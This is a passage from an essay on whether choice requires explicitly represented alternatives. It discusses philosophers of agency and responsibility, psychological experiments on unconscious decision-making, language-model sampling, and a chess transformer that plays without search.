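List's condition of causal control seems to rule out saying that the machine chooses, even though treating it as a person with beliefs would predict its replies quite well. When someone comes to believe that the shop is shut, much of what they say and do changes. The table has no state like that, because editing one entry changes only one reply at one point in one conversation. So a system's inner organisation matters even on List's view, although the format of its alternatives does not, and examining the system's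 internals can overturn the evidence from a successful explanation.

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but thinks that its linguistic behaviour reveals this. Ben-Yami compares the machine to a man who woos someone with poetry that a friend is whispering to him. The comparison is useful here because it concerns whose words the man is speaking. Programmers selected every reply in the machine's table, so if anyone chose the replies, the programmers did.

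Block rules out one kind of process but does not say which others are good enough. He imagines Martians who behave as we do but have very different psychological mechanisms, and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. It could likewise be chauvinism to deny that an agent chooses just because it represents its alternatives in an unfamiliar form, or does not represent them separately at all.

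### Options that seem open

List asks what observers must assume about an agent. One can also ask what the agent must assume about itself. Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, starts with a hiker who stops at a fork and wonders which path to take. The hiker says he can take either path, depending on which he chooses, and that as far as he can tell nothing will make him choose one or the other. Kapitan turns these remarks into a definition. An agent presumes that an act is open to it if and only if it presumes two things:

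- It would do the act if and only if it chose to.
- Whatever set of its own beliefs one takes, that set settles neither that it will do the act nor that it won't.

Several acts count as alternatives only if the agent presumes that each is open to it and that it can't do all of them.

The second clause addresses cases like Nadia's. Nadia is in an ice cream shop and believes she would eat chocolate if she chose to. But she dislikes the taste, fears a rash, and is convinced that these facts will stop her from choosing it. Chocolate is therefore not an open alternative for her, and she deliberates only about the other 32 flavours.

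Several philosophers, including Richard Taylor and Peter van Inwagen, had argued that people who deliberate must believe that nothing has yet determined their choice. Determinists would then contradict themselves whenever they deliberated. Kapitan avoids this problem by making the openness of an option depend on the agent's own beliefs. Suppose an astrologer has persuaded Nadia that the stars already rule out one of the 32 flavours, without telling her which. She still has reason to deliberate about what to order, since for all she believes she might choose any of them. List also allows for alternatives in a deterministic world, but he does so by describing the agent more coarsely, whereas Kapitan relies on the agent's incomplete beliefs about its future.

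Kapitan suggests that the analysis probably applies to all choice, even without conscious deliberation, because deciding means selecting among presumed alternatives. Even if he is right, the alternatives could be implicit rather than explicitly represented, because he uses "presume" in a weak sense. The agent need not be conscious of the presumption or able to put it into words, and it may only be a disposition. For example, a person who reaches for a door handle takes it for granted that the door will open if they push, but may have no separate inner state with that content.

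The junction planner roughly meets the first clause. Its labels L and R control the wheels, and it deletes a label when it learns that the corridor is blocked. The second clause is harder to meet because it concerns the agent's beliefs about its own beliefs, and a simple planner has none. One could say that by deleting blocked corridors and searching the rest, the robot presumes that the rest are open. Kapitan writes of dispositions, which allows this reading, but the reading stretches his account a long way because he was describing people who can think about themselves.

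### Responsibility without an alternative

People often try to avoid blame by saying that they had no choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) gives the principle behind this excuse, which is that a person is morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that the principle is false.

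In the main example of Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not intervene unless he has to. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide, perhaps because Jones's face always twitches before one kind of decision and never before the other. If Jones is about to decide the wrong way, Black will force him, with a threat, a potion or direct interference in his brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt holds that he is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, because the lack of an alternative played no part in why he acted.

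An engineer could do the same to the junction planner by adding a guard circuit that forces a left turn whenever the planner is about to select right. The planner compares 10 with 4 and selects left, so the guard does nothing. On Schwarz's account, turning right is no longer an option, because no change in what the robot predicts or values would make it turn right. But the robot has gone through the same steps as one without a guard, and if it still has two alternatives, they exist only in its own model.

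Frankfurt's argument leaves open whether responsibility needs represented alternatives, even if choosing takes alternatives and they don't have to be real. The argument sets aside only what made no difference to why Jones acted. If Jones considered another action and rejected it, the thought of that action was part of how he came to act, so the argument can't set it aside. If he acted on the first idea that came to him, he had no such thought, and the argument doesn't establish whether he is any less responsible.

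Vihvelin, in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, agrees with Frankfurt that free will is compatible with determinism, but thinks stories like Frankfurt's give no good reason to abandon the common-sense principle. List also keeps alternatives as a requirement. Frankfurt himself admits that it is in a way up to Jones whether he acts on his own or because Black makes him. A defender of the principle can say this is still an alternative, though a thin one.

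### Being conscious of what makes an act matter

The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014) that people are morally responsible for an act only if they are conscious of the facts that, as they see it, make the act good or bad. He calls this the consciousness thesis, and Caruso (2015) sets out the steps of the argument in *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*. People don't have to be conscious of everything that influences them, because then nobody would be responsible for anything. Levy uses "conscious" to mean roughly access conscious, which requires that the person can retrieve the information easily, with only ordinary cues, and that it is currently shaping what they think or do.

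Levy's argument relies on the global workspace, because he holds that only content broadcast there comes into contact with the full range of a person's beliefs, values and goals. He applies this to the two main theories of responsibility. One theory is that people are responsible for acts that express who they are. Levy replies that an attitude cannot express the person as a whole if it has never come into contact with their other attitudes. The other theory is that people are responsible for acts they control, in the sense that they would recognise reasons to act differently and respond to at least some of them. Levy replies that people can't assess a fact as a reason if they are unaware of it.

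His most dramatic example is Kenneth Parks. In May 1987 Parks got up from his couch, drove 23 kilometres to his in-laws' home, choked his father-in-law unconscious and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. Parks said he had been sleepwalking. He and many of his relatives had a history of it, and two sleep studies found abnormalities. He was acquitted, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal.

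Levy explains such behaviour by appeal to action scripts, chains of well-practised movements in which each triggers the next, as when a driver changes gear. A person following a script can respond to some cues, such as the layout of the streets, but only to those they learned to respond to while acquiring the script. Parks was not conscious that he was stabbing an innocent person or that she was begging him to stop, so these facts could not engage his values. Another sleeper got up, logged on to her email and sent friends three invitations to dinner and drinks within six minutes, but remembered none of it.

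Sleepwalkers are an easy case because they are barely conscious of anything, but Levy makes the same claim about people who are wide awake. In an experiment by Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), participants compared a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One candidate was streetwise and the other well educated, and the experimenters varied which was which. Participants rated the man as better qualified either way and gave more weight to whichever quality he had. They were conscious of the criterion they cited but not of the preference that led them to it. Levy accepts that the decision was sexist but argues that participants are not directly responsible for that sexism if they would have rejected it had they noticed it.

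He treats a well-known study of Princeton seminary students differently. On their way to give a talk, the students passed a man who was slumped in a doorway, coughing and moaning. Of those told to hurry, 10% stopped to help, compared with 63% of those under no time pressure. The students may not have known how much the hurry affected them, but they did know that they were walking past someone who seemed to need help. As far as consciousness is concerned, they can be responsible. (Levy believes for separate reasons, to do with luck, that nobody is ever truly responsible for anything. His thesis states only a necessary condition.)

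The thesis requires the moral character of the act a person performs to be in the workspace, but not the alternatives to that act. A student who knows what it means to walk past the man meets this condition, even if the thought of stopping never comes up. Levy's argument is also about responsibility, which is not the same as choice. The participants in the police chief study surely chose the male candidate, whether or not they were responsible for the sexism of their choice.

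### Attitudes that are only available

Nomy Arpaly, Angela Smith and George Sher all reject the consciousness thesis, largely because of everyday examples. Arpaly discusses Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while sincerely believing that helping him is wrong. She thinks Huck deserves praise because he responds to Jim's humanity, although he doesn't recognise this as a moral reason. Smith begins with forgetting a close friend's birthday, which we may resent because it suggests the friendship matters too little. In one of Sher's cases, a mother collecting her children from school gets drawn into a dispute and forgets the dog in her hot car. She is never conscious of the danger while the dog overheats, but we still blame her.

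Levy questions whether our reactions to hidden attitudes are good evidence. In the blog post *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, he suspects that we imagine and judge people whose ordinary beliefs happen to be unconscious. An implicit attitude may be nothing like a belief and just an association, for instance between men and careers. This is a fair concern about the police chief study, but it has little bearing on the dog case, because the mother had an ordinary belief that the dog was in the car, and it failed to come to mind.

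Timmerman and Clancy (2015), in a review of *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, offer the critics a more precise reply. Many unconscious attitudes could enter the workspace if something prompted them. They suggest that if a man with sexist attitudes cared enough about equality, he would notice those attitudes and change them. His failure to do so may show that his other attitudes are compatible with the sexist ones, in which case the sexist attitudes do express who he is. The same reply works for control, since an attitude he would revise if he cared enough is still responsive to reasons.

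Timmerman and Clancy's reply is closer to Levy's position than it appears, because his definition of consciousness already includes information that a person can retrieve with ordinary cues. They disagree with him about how easy the retrieval must be. They seem to be right about the forgotten birthday, because people who care about a date usually find a way to remember it. Their reply is less convincing for the police chief study, because a participant who cared deeply about fairness and asked themselves why they preferred the man might well have come up with the same criterion again, and it would have sounded reasonable.

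Other critics, Matt King and Peter Carruthers, argued in 2012 that we are never conscious of our attitudes, not even our decisions and intentions, so a theory of responsibility had better not require it. Levy answered in *A role for consciousness after all* that philosophers need not worry about the evidence King and Carruthers cite. King and Carruthers adopt the workspace account of access consciousness in *Responsibility and Consciousness* (2022), so the disagreement is not about the workspace. Caruso accepts the thesis that moral responsibility requires consciousness, but his reply, *If Consciousness is Necessary for Moral Responsibility, then People are Less Responsible than We Think*, draws a harsher conclusion from it than Levy does.

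The reply from availability would considerably lower the standard for an artificial agent. A robot would need a reliable way to bring up a morally important fact when it mattered, but it would not have to broadcast every such fact before it acted. A memory search or a simple alarm might be enough.

### Moral agency without experience

Levy's thesis does not cover what consciousness feels like. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) asks whether a robot that felt nothing could be a moral agent, meaning one that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible. Some writers deny that it could. The philosopher Carissa Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies" and argues that an agent needs at least some sense of pleasure and pain to understand why harming someone is wrong.

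Semler goes through four abilities that moral agency requires and argues that none of them depends on experience.

- Action: the agent needs beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport because of it, without the belief feeling like anything.
- Moral concepts: a robot could know that those in pain want it to stop and that causing pain is bad, without knowing how pain feels.
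- Responsiveness to moral reasons.
- Moral understanding: the agent must be able to explain why something is wrong and apply the explanation to new cases.

Semler illustrates the parts of the third ability with a version of our junction. Aleks can go home by a quick path, where he would injure a bystander, or by a slower path where nobody gets hurt. To have the ability, he must notice that the injury is morally relevant, treat it as a reason against the quick path, and be able to change course because of it. A planner could plausibly do all this by predicting the injury and giving it a large negative value. Véliz would object that the robot does not feel moved by the reason. Semler replies that people also act on moral reasons when they don't feel moved by them, or when their feelings favor the opposite action.

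Semler's argument is weakest on moral understanding. Semler points out that we can understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus without knowing what octopus pain is like. But people who understand this have felt pain themselves, and Véliz claims that some such experience is necessary. Semler concedes that no known being has moral understanding without any experience, so this part of the case is speculative. But it does put the burden of proof on those who think a feeling must be present.

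Semler, citing Levy, calls access consciousness straightforwardly necessary for moral agency. To be a moral agent, a robot would therefore need to make morally relevant information available to memory, reasoning and other systems, which is close to what a workspace does. An agent without moral concepts, such as a toddler or an ape, can still choose what to eat without meeting this requirement.

### Sampling and commitment

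The computer scientist Joseph Keshet denies that today's language models choose anything. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives each possible next token a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token *i*, and *T*, the temperature, controls how evenly the probabilities are spread. The program then draws a token at random with these probabilities. Suppose a language model steers the junction robot and the only possible tokens are "left", with a score of 2, and "right", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the robot goes left 73% of the time. At 0.5, it goes left 88% of the time. Developers can also have the program always take the highest-scoring token, in which case the robot always goes left.

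Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that variation of this kind is mere randomness and does not make the model the author of what it does. He is right about the draw, because when an unlucky draw makes the robot turn right, nothing explains why it turned right this time and left the last time. But the draw is only the final step. Before it, the network processed the situation and scored left above right, and if the program takes the top score, there is no draw. So the case against choice has to rest on what happens before the sampling.

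Keshet argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that makes commitments, meaning one that can recognise its acts as its own and answer for them. Such an agent's inner states must have meaning for the agent itself. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there is no dog is mistaken, whereas a thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C has malfunctioned, and its reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer in this respect. He includes models that write out several lines of reasoning and select the most frequent answer, because they don't recognise the alternatives as competing reasons or endorse any of them. If he is right, making a model's alternatives more explicit would not turn its selections into choices.

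List could accept part of Keshet's conclusion, since he also thinks that moral responsibility requires more than the ability to choose, including a capacity for moral thought. But he would reject the inference from how the models work to the claim that they don't choose. Keshet writes that mappings from inputs to probabilities fully describe how the models operate. Cells and chemistry fully describe a human being in the same sense, yet we still need beliefs and desires to explain why people vote as they do. Keshet also objects that treating something as an agent is only a useful way of predicting it. This objection is stronger against Dennett, who defines agency by that usefulness, than against List, who treats the usefulness as evidence of agency. List also cites Levinstein and Herrmann (2025), who argue that a system trained only to predict text might develop real beliefs because they help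 it predict, and that whether it has done so is largely a question for experiment.

Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. He describes models that learn to predict the next token of human text and start sampling only after training. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model samples its own answers during training and the training strengthens whatever led to a high score. When the reward depends on the outcome of many steps, this resembles the instrumental learning that Butlin takes as the mark of a minimal agent. The statistics of human text therefore no longer explain everything the model has learned to do, though this does not show that the model is committed to anything.

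Keshet's best evidence is that models are inconsistent. A model may state in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, justify breaking them in another, and be unable to reconcile the two. This should worry List as well, because causal control requires an intention to lead to the same action in similar circumstances. Suppose researchers gave the model that steers the robot the goal of recharging and then reworded the rest of its instructions. If the rewording made it turn right, the goal would not be in control, and List's own criteria would count against saying that the model chooses. If it kept turning left, and turned right when they changed the goal to fetching the tool, List would have good grounds for saying that it chooses. Keshet could still answer that neither goal meant anything to the model, but he offers no test for whether a goal has such meaning.

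## What people can and cannot choose without awareness

Levy's account of responsibility assumes that information outside the workspace can influence what people do, but only in a narrow way. Psychologists have tested the limits of this influence by keeping something out of people's awareness and checking whether their choices still reflect it. Depending on the experiment, this may be a symbol, a rule, or the thinking that leads up to the choice.

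### Choosing a car while solving anagrams

*On Making the Right Choice* (Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues, 2006) makes the boldest claim for unconscious choice. It argues that conscious thought is precise but can take in only a little information at a time, so it should work well for simple choices, such as oven mitts, and badly for complex ones, such as cars. Unconscious thought, which the paper defines as thinking about a problem while attention is elsewhere, should be less precise but better at handling a lot of information.

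In the first study, people read about four imaginary cars, each described by either 4 or 12 attributes. The best car had 75% good attributes, two others had 50% and the worst had 25%. For the next four minutes, some people thought about the cars while others, who knew they would have to choose one afterwards, solved anagrams. The people who thought about the cars usually picked the best one when there were 4 attributes, but did poorly when there were 12. The distracted people did about equally well with 4 and 12. Each of the four groups had only 18 to 22 people. A second study, with 12 to 14 people per group, found the same pattern in how people rated the cars.

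The other two studies were about real purchases. Among 49 students, those who had thought more about a simple product were more satisfied with it (*r* = 0.57), while those who had thought more about a complex product were less satisfied (*r* = −0.56). A comparison of 27 IKEA customers with 27 department store customers gave similar results. But Dijksterhuis and colleagues counted people who reported little conscious thought as unconscious thinkers, and some of these people may not have thought about the purchase at all. The researchers nevertheless recommend leaving complex matters to the unconscious, and see no reason why this shouldn't extend to politics and management.

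Later attempts to repeat the effect were split almost evenly between successes and failures. Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) therefore tested 399 students under the conditions that defenders of the effect considered best for producing it. Each student chose one of four cars and one of four apartments, making one choice after deliberating and the other after three minutes of word-search puzzles. Guessing would have picked the best option 25% of the time. The students picked it 58.2% of the time after deliberating and 61.9% after the puzzles, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

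In six earlier experiments by proponents of the effect, the figures were 31% after deliberation and 62% after distraction. The distracted students in the replication therefore did as well as the distracted participants in those experiments, but the students who deliberated did nearly twice as well as the earlier participants who had deliberated. Nieuwenstein and colleagues calculated that the new data were 7.83 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was an effect of the size the earlier experiments suggested.

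They also combined 61 published comparisons, including their own. Twelve significantly favoured distraction, four favoured deliberation and 45 showed no significant difference. The average advantage for distraction was 0.15 standard deviations, but it fell to 0.018 after they corrected for small studies with unfavourable results that had probably gone unpublished. A separate meta-analysis of doctors' decisions, *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015), found no significant benefit from distraction.

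Even a reliable advantage for distraction would not show that people think unconsciously while they solve anagrams. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, point out that distracted people must also be compared with people who choose immediately, because both may be using an impression they formed while reading. In one study by defenders of the effect, 60% of participants had already decided by the time they finished reading. The impression could be as simple as a running total for each car, with 1 added for each good attribute and 1 subtracted for each bad one. A car with 9 good attributes and 3 bad ones would end on 6, and a car with 3 good and 9 bad ones on −6. The reader would then have one number per car, like the junction robot with stored values, and could still tell which car was best after any amount of time spent on anagrams.

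A 2011 study by Marius Usher and colleagues is hard to explain this way. They had people rate the importance of each attribute beforehand, then designed a best option for each person. Almost 70% of distracted people chose it, compared with fewer than 30% of those who thought carefully. Distracted people still had a small advantage in another experiment, where the distraction came between batches of information and people were less likely to have made up their minds. Newell and Shanks concede that this remains a challenge for their explanation.

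Comparing possibilities carefully seems to help only people who know enough to evaluate them. In a study of medical diagnosis that Newell and Shanks describe, experienced doctors were 50% more accurate on complex cases when they worked through them with a structured method than when they answered immediately. Novices were less accurate after deliberating.

These experiments give little reason to believe that a powerful unconscious process compares cars while people are busy with something else. They suggest that a few minutes of explicit comparison adds little once people have formed an impression. The students who could stop deliberating whenever they liked took 23 seconds on average and did no worse than those who had to continue for three minutes. But everyone had consciously read about every option, so the experiments can't show what people choose when they are unaware of the relevant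 information.

### How to tell that someone is unaware

In another well-known experiment, people saw everything they were shown but seemed unaware of what they had learned from it. The Iowa Gambling Task has four decks of cards. Two pay $100 a card but carry such heavy penalties that they lose $25 a card on average. The other two pay $50 a card and gain $25 on average. Antoine Bechara and colleagues reported in 1997 that people began to favour the good decks before they realised which ones were good.

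Newell and Shanks found that the early preference for the good decks in this report was not statistically significant and that the test of awareness was too weak. Bechara's team had asked open questions, such as what people knew about the game, and nobody showed relevant knowledge before the thirtieth card. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland instead asked people to rate each deck and estimate its winnings. People's answers were, if anything, more accurate than their choices, and by the twentieth card 80% gave a good deck their highest rating.

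A test of awareness must also cover the information that people used. In the 1970s, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right but explained their choice by its quality. Position seems to have influenced them without their knowledge. Newell and Shanks suggest, however, that the shoppers may have gone from left to right, comparing each pair with the one before and preferring the new pair if it was no worse. With identical stockings, this rule always selects the last pair. The shoppers would then have been right to say that they had judged by quality.

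If this explanation is right, the shoppers compared represented alternatives throughout and were unaware only of a side effect of their method. From this and similar cases, Newell and Shanks conclude that we have little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions. But weak evidence for such influences does not prove that people have none, and a better test would hide the relevant information completely.

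### Learning from symbols that nobody sees

*Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* (Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues, 2008) tested whether 20 people could learn to make choices based on symbols they couldn't see. On each trial, an abstract symbol appeared for 33 or 50 milliseconds between two masking images. People then chose between a safe response, which earned nothing, and a risky one. The risky response won £1 after one symbol, lost £1 after another, and did neither after a third. Since people couldn't see the symbols, the researchers told them to follow their intuition.

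By the end, people responded correctly 63% of the time on average and won an average of £7.50, whereas guessing would have earned them nothing. In a separate test, they correctly judged whether two masked symbols were the same or different only 48% of the time. The researchers modelled the choices with the same update rule that the value-learning junction robot uses. Activity in the ventral striatum, a deep brain region involved in reward, followed the values the model predicted.

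If this result were sound, it would be a clear case of choice without awareness of what favours one alternative. But the learning was poor. Pessiglione and colleagues say people would have needed only a trial or two to learn from visible symbols. Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, also reported learning from symbols that people could not see, but only when they were attending to the place where the symbol appeared.

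The result has not held up well. *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning* (Skora, Livermore and colleagues, 2023) repeated the original design and added an analysis that could distinguish evidence of no learning from a lack of evidence. The open-science project FORRT, in its replication atlas entry on *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, lists the attempt as a failure that found "evidence for absence of unconscious learning".

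People might still learn something that their choices don't show. *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning* (Skora, Livermore and colleagues, 2022) looked for signs of this in the heartbeat, which normally slows more after bad news than after good. When people had seen the symbol, the gap between heartbeats was about 23 milliseconds longer after a loss than after a win. When they hadn't seen it, the difference was less than 1 millisecond. However, there were too few trials with visible symbols to show whether people had learned from those either, which weakens the comparison.

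Perhaps people need awareness to learn what a symbol means but not to use what they have learned. Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024), in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, tested this by letting people learn with the symbols in plain view and then masking the same symbols. People had to press a key for a rewarding symbol and hold back for a punishing one. The researchers measured how well people told the two apart with

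$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where *H* is the share of rewarding symbols for which the person pressed the key, *F* is the share of punishing symbols for which they pressed it, and *z* converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who presses equally often for both scores 0. Someone who presses for 93% of the rewarding symbols and 7% of the punishing ones scores about 2.9.

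People scored 2.90 on average with visible symbols. When the researchers masked the symbols people had just learned, the score was −0.26, which did not differ reliably from zero. People scored 0.03 during learning with a pair of symbols they had never seen unmasked. So 70 trials of conscious practice did not help people respond to a symbol they couldn't see. The researchers excluded any trial on which a person correctly and confidently described the symbol's symmetry. This may also have removed the trials on which the brain processed the symbol best, but that can hardly explain why scores fell to zero.

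### Habits fail too

If awareness matters mainly for new or flexible choices, well-practised habits should survive without it. The workspace view suggests this, because Dehaene and Naccache hold in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that automatic processing can run without awareness.

Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025), in *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, tested directly whether habits work without awareness of the stimulus. People practised taking or passing up symbols that stood for ice creams, with 100 trials for each of four symbols. Then, much as in the spoiled-food experiments with rats, the researchers changed which ice creams were worth collecting, so the practised response became wrong for half the symbols. When the 75 people in the final analysis could see the symbols, they did worse where the old response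 was wrong, as expected if they had formed habits. When masks hid the symbols, they performed no better than chance and showed no bias towards the old responses.

This result could mean that habits of this kind need awareness, in which case awareness matters for much more than deliberate choice. Or the mask may interrupt the brain's processing of the symbol so early that nothing useful reaches the processes that select an action. In that case, we can learn little about choice in particular from the experiments with masks, because a reflex would also fail if its trigger never arrived. Skora and colleagues note that people can learn to associate a sound with a picture under similar masking, so at least some information seems to get through. That counts against the second explanation, though learning an association may need a weaker signal than selecting an action does.

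Recent evidence also suggests that the brain can hold on to something a person has not seen. *Replicating the unconscious working memory effect* (2026), a preregistered study by several laboratories, reports that when people said they had not seen a cue, they still remembered it with 55% accuracy. The analysis predicted 52% accuracy for a person who could not detect the cues at all. Both figures were reliably above chance, so unseen information can apparently last long enough to be useful in a choice. However, the task tested memory rather than choice, and an advantage this small would not help much with a difficult choice.

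### Avoiding the answer that comes to mind

In most experiments on unconscious perception, any information that people take in helps them do the task. That makes it hard to tell whether they used it deliberately or it simply biased them towards an answer. An exclusion task separates the two by asking people to avoid the answer that the information suggests.

James Debner and Larry Jacoby used such a task in 1994. It works roughly as follows:

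1. A word such as "table" flashes on a screen, followed by a mask.
2. The person sees the first letters, "tab", and has to complete them to make a word.
3. The instruction is to use any word except the one that flashed, so "tablet" would be a correct answer and "table" a wrong one.
4. The researchers compare how often people answer "table" with how often they do so when no such word has flashed.

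Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of people answer "table" when they have seen no word. If "table" flashes long enough for people to see it clearly, the figure might drop to 5%, because they know which word to avoid. If the flash has no effect, the figure should stay at 20%. If it rises to 35%, the flash has made people more likely to give the word they were trying to avoid. Debner and Jacoby found such a rise with very brief flashes and a fall with longer ones. Dividing people's attention also made it harder for them to exclude the word.

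Navindra Persaud and Alan Cowey used the same logic in 2008 with GY, a man with blindsight. Damage to his visual cortex had left him blind on one side by ordinary standards, although he could often guess correctly where something had appeared there. Persaud and Cowey asked him to name the location, up or down, where the target had *not* appeared. He could do this on his sighted side, but on his blind side he tended to name the target's actual location.

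GY was wrong more often than he would have been by guessing, so his brain had registered where the target was. With only two locations, he only had to choose the other one, but he apparently could not combine the information with an instruction to act against it. Similarly, when "table" comes to mind for a person completing "tab", they have no reason to reject it unless they are aware that it was just on the screen.

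These results are some of the best evidence that awareness helps people override a ready response. They fit the workspace view well, because broadcasting the word would make it available to whatever process applies the instruction. (Researchers have since given the language model Claude a related test of naming and avoiding.) But the results don't show that every agent would need a broadcast to do this. People have difficulty making the necessary connection on request, whereas an engineer could build it into the junction robot. With a sensor for the target's location and a single wire that reverses the signal, the robot would name the wrong location every time.

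A critic can also say that people in the word experiment had some awareness of the word. Someone may glimpse it, be too unsure of it to rule it out, and give it as an answer. The experiment would then show that overriding a response takes clear rather than faint awareness. This would weaken the evidence about unconscious perception more than the evidence that awareness gives people control.

### Stopping at a signal nobody sees

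Simon van Gaal and colleagues found that an unseen signal can sometimes make people hold back a response, so overriding a response does not always require awareness. In their experiments, people responded by default unless a "no-go" signal appeared, and masks hid some of these signals. According to Skora and colleagues' summary of this research, the hidden signals activated prefrontal areas involved in inhibition, slowed people's responses, and sometimes stopped them altogether.

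Unconscious information can oppose a ready response as well as promote one, and its effects can reach the prefrontal cortex, which workspace theorists associate with conscious control. The broad claim that inhibition requires awareness is therefore false, or at least needs qualification, and this limits what exclusion tasks can prove.

The two sets of results are compatible if the effect of an unseen signal depends on whether people can prepare their response. In the stopping task, the signal always means the same thing, so a person can prepare the response and an unseen signal only has to trigger it. In the word task, the forbidden answer changes on every trial, so nobody can prepare to avoid "table" before it has flashed. Skora and colleagues make a related suggestion, that cancelling a default action may not require awareness of the cue, while actively selecting between two responses may.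 They add that van Gaal's experiments mixed hidden signals with visible ones, so seeing the visible signals may have reminded participants what the hidden ones meant.

Neither explanation is well established. The people in the ice-cream experiment had also prepared their responses, over 100 trials per symbol, yet hidden symbols did not trigger them. The experiments used different masks and gave people different amounts of time to respond, which could explain the different results. Only an experiment that compared stopping and selecting under the same mask would settle the question.

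### What Libet's experiments were about

A more radical argument holds that awareness comes too late to matter for any choice. It goes back to a study the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet published in 1983, in which people flexed a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it. They watched a spot moving round a clock face and noted where it was when they first felt the urge to move. The build-up of voltage known as the readiness potential began about half a second before the movement, but people dated their urge to only about a fifth of a second before it. Many readers concluded that the brain decides before the person is aware of deciding.

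Libet's participants had no reason to move at one moment instead of another, so on Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's definition they were picking rather than choosing. His results support a conclusion about choosing only if choosing starts in the brain the same way. The donation experiment by Maoz and colleagues undermines this assumption, because the readiness potential was largely missing before deliberate key presses. If the potential is not a general sign that the brain has decided, we can infer little from its early start before a wrist movement about when people choose a job or a charity.

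That removes an argument against conscious choice, but it is not evidence that choice is conscious. Other brain activity, which the electrodes did not pick up or the researchers did not look for, might settle a deliberate decision before the person is aware of it. Newell and Shanks discuss Libet's work only briefly for a different reason: it is unclear what people are deciding in such tasks and what information they rely on. Because people have no reason for moving their wrist when they do, the task is poorly suited to studying how reasons, conscious or not, influence choice.

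### Unaware of what?

Newell and Shanks list five points in a decision where awareness might be missing. A doctor, for instance, might not notice whether a diagnosis turned out to be right, might not know that a symptom predicts an illness, might not notice the symptom, might not know how it affected the diagnosis, or might be unaware of making a judgement at all. The list does not include being unaware of the alternatives, and almost none of the experiments test for it. The people who responded to masked symbols knew they could press the key or hold back. GY knew the possible answers were "up" and "down", and the distracted car buyers knew there were four cars.

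The experiments therefore bear only indirectly on whether an agent must represent its alternatives explicitly to choose. They suggest that people usually need to be aware of the fact that favours one alternative over another, at least when that fact is a brief visual signal. A person could meet this condition while aware of only one course of action, like the fire officers who acted on the first option that came to mind. To test this directly, researchers would have to hide an alternative while leaving the reasons for and against it visible, and then check whether people still took it into account.

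Applying these results to machines is also risky. A mask hides a symbol by cutting short the brain's processing of it, which both removes awareness and weakens the signal, so either change could explain why people then fail to choose correctly. In an artificial network, a researcher can leave a signal at full strength and block only its route to other processes. A network also may not share the human difficulty with reversing an answer on request, since training might build the necessary connection.

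## Game-playing and navigating networks

Games suit this kind of intervention because the rules fix the alternatives and a strong program can work out which one was best. Many game-playing networks receive a position and produce a move with no search written into them. Such a network might choose well without representing alternatives, as Dreyfus thought human experts do, or it might have learned to represent them during training.

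### Chess without search

A conventional chess program tries a move, then the possible replies, then its own next moves, and scores the positions it reaches. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) investigated how well a network can play without this kind of search. An earlier version of the paper was titled "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search".

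The team took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a very strong chess program that uses search, analyze each legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds. This produced estimated chances of winning for 15.3 billion moves and would have taken a single processor 8,864 days. The team then trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict these estimates. The largest had 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

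In fast games against people on Lichess, the largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and it can't have done so from memory, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data. But against other programs, its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap: people resign lost games that programs would play on, ratings from the two groups of opponents may not be comparable, and programs exploit the network's occasional tactical blunders more effectively.

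An agent can therefore choose well in a demanding game without searching when it moves. But Stockfish had searched beforehand, just as the engineer gives the junction robot its fixed rule before it acts. The network does more than a fixed rule, since it also plays well in positions Stockfish never scored for it.

The lack of search does cause problems in some positions. When several moves all seem certain to win, the network gives them the same top score. It also has no record of its previous move, so it may start on one winning plan, switch to another and fail to win. Ruoss and colleagues had to use Stockfish to choose the move in such cases. A small version of the network was rated 2054 at ordinary chess but only 1539 at Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares. This drop somewhat supports the weaker claim, that agents without explicit alternatives choose badly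 in new situations. The evidence would be stronger if a searching program had lost less under the same change, but the team did not test one.

### Who lists the moves

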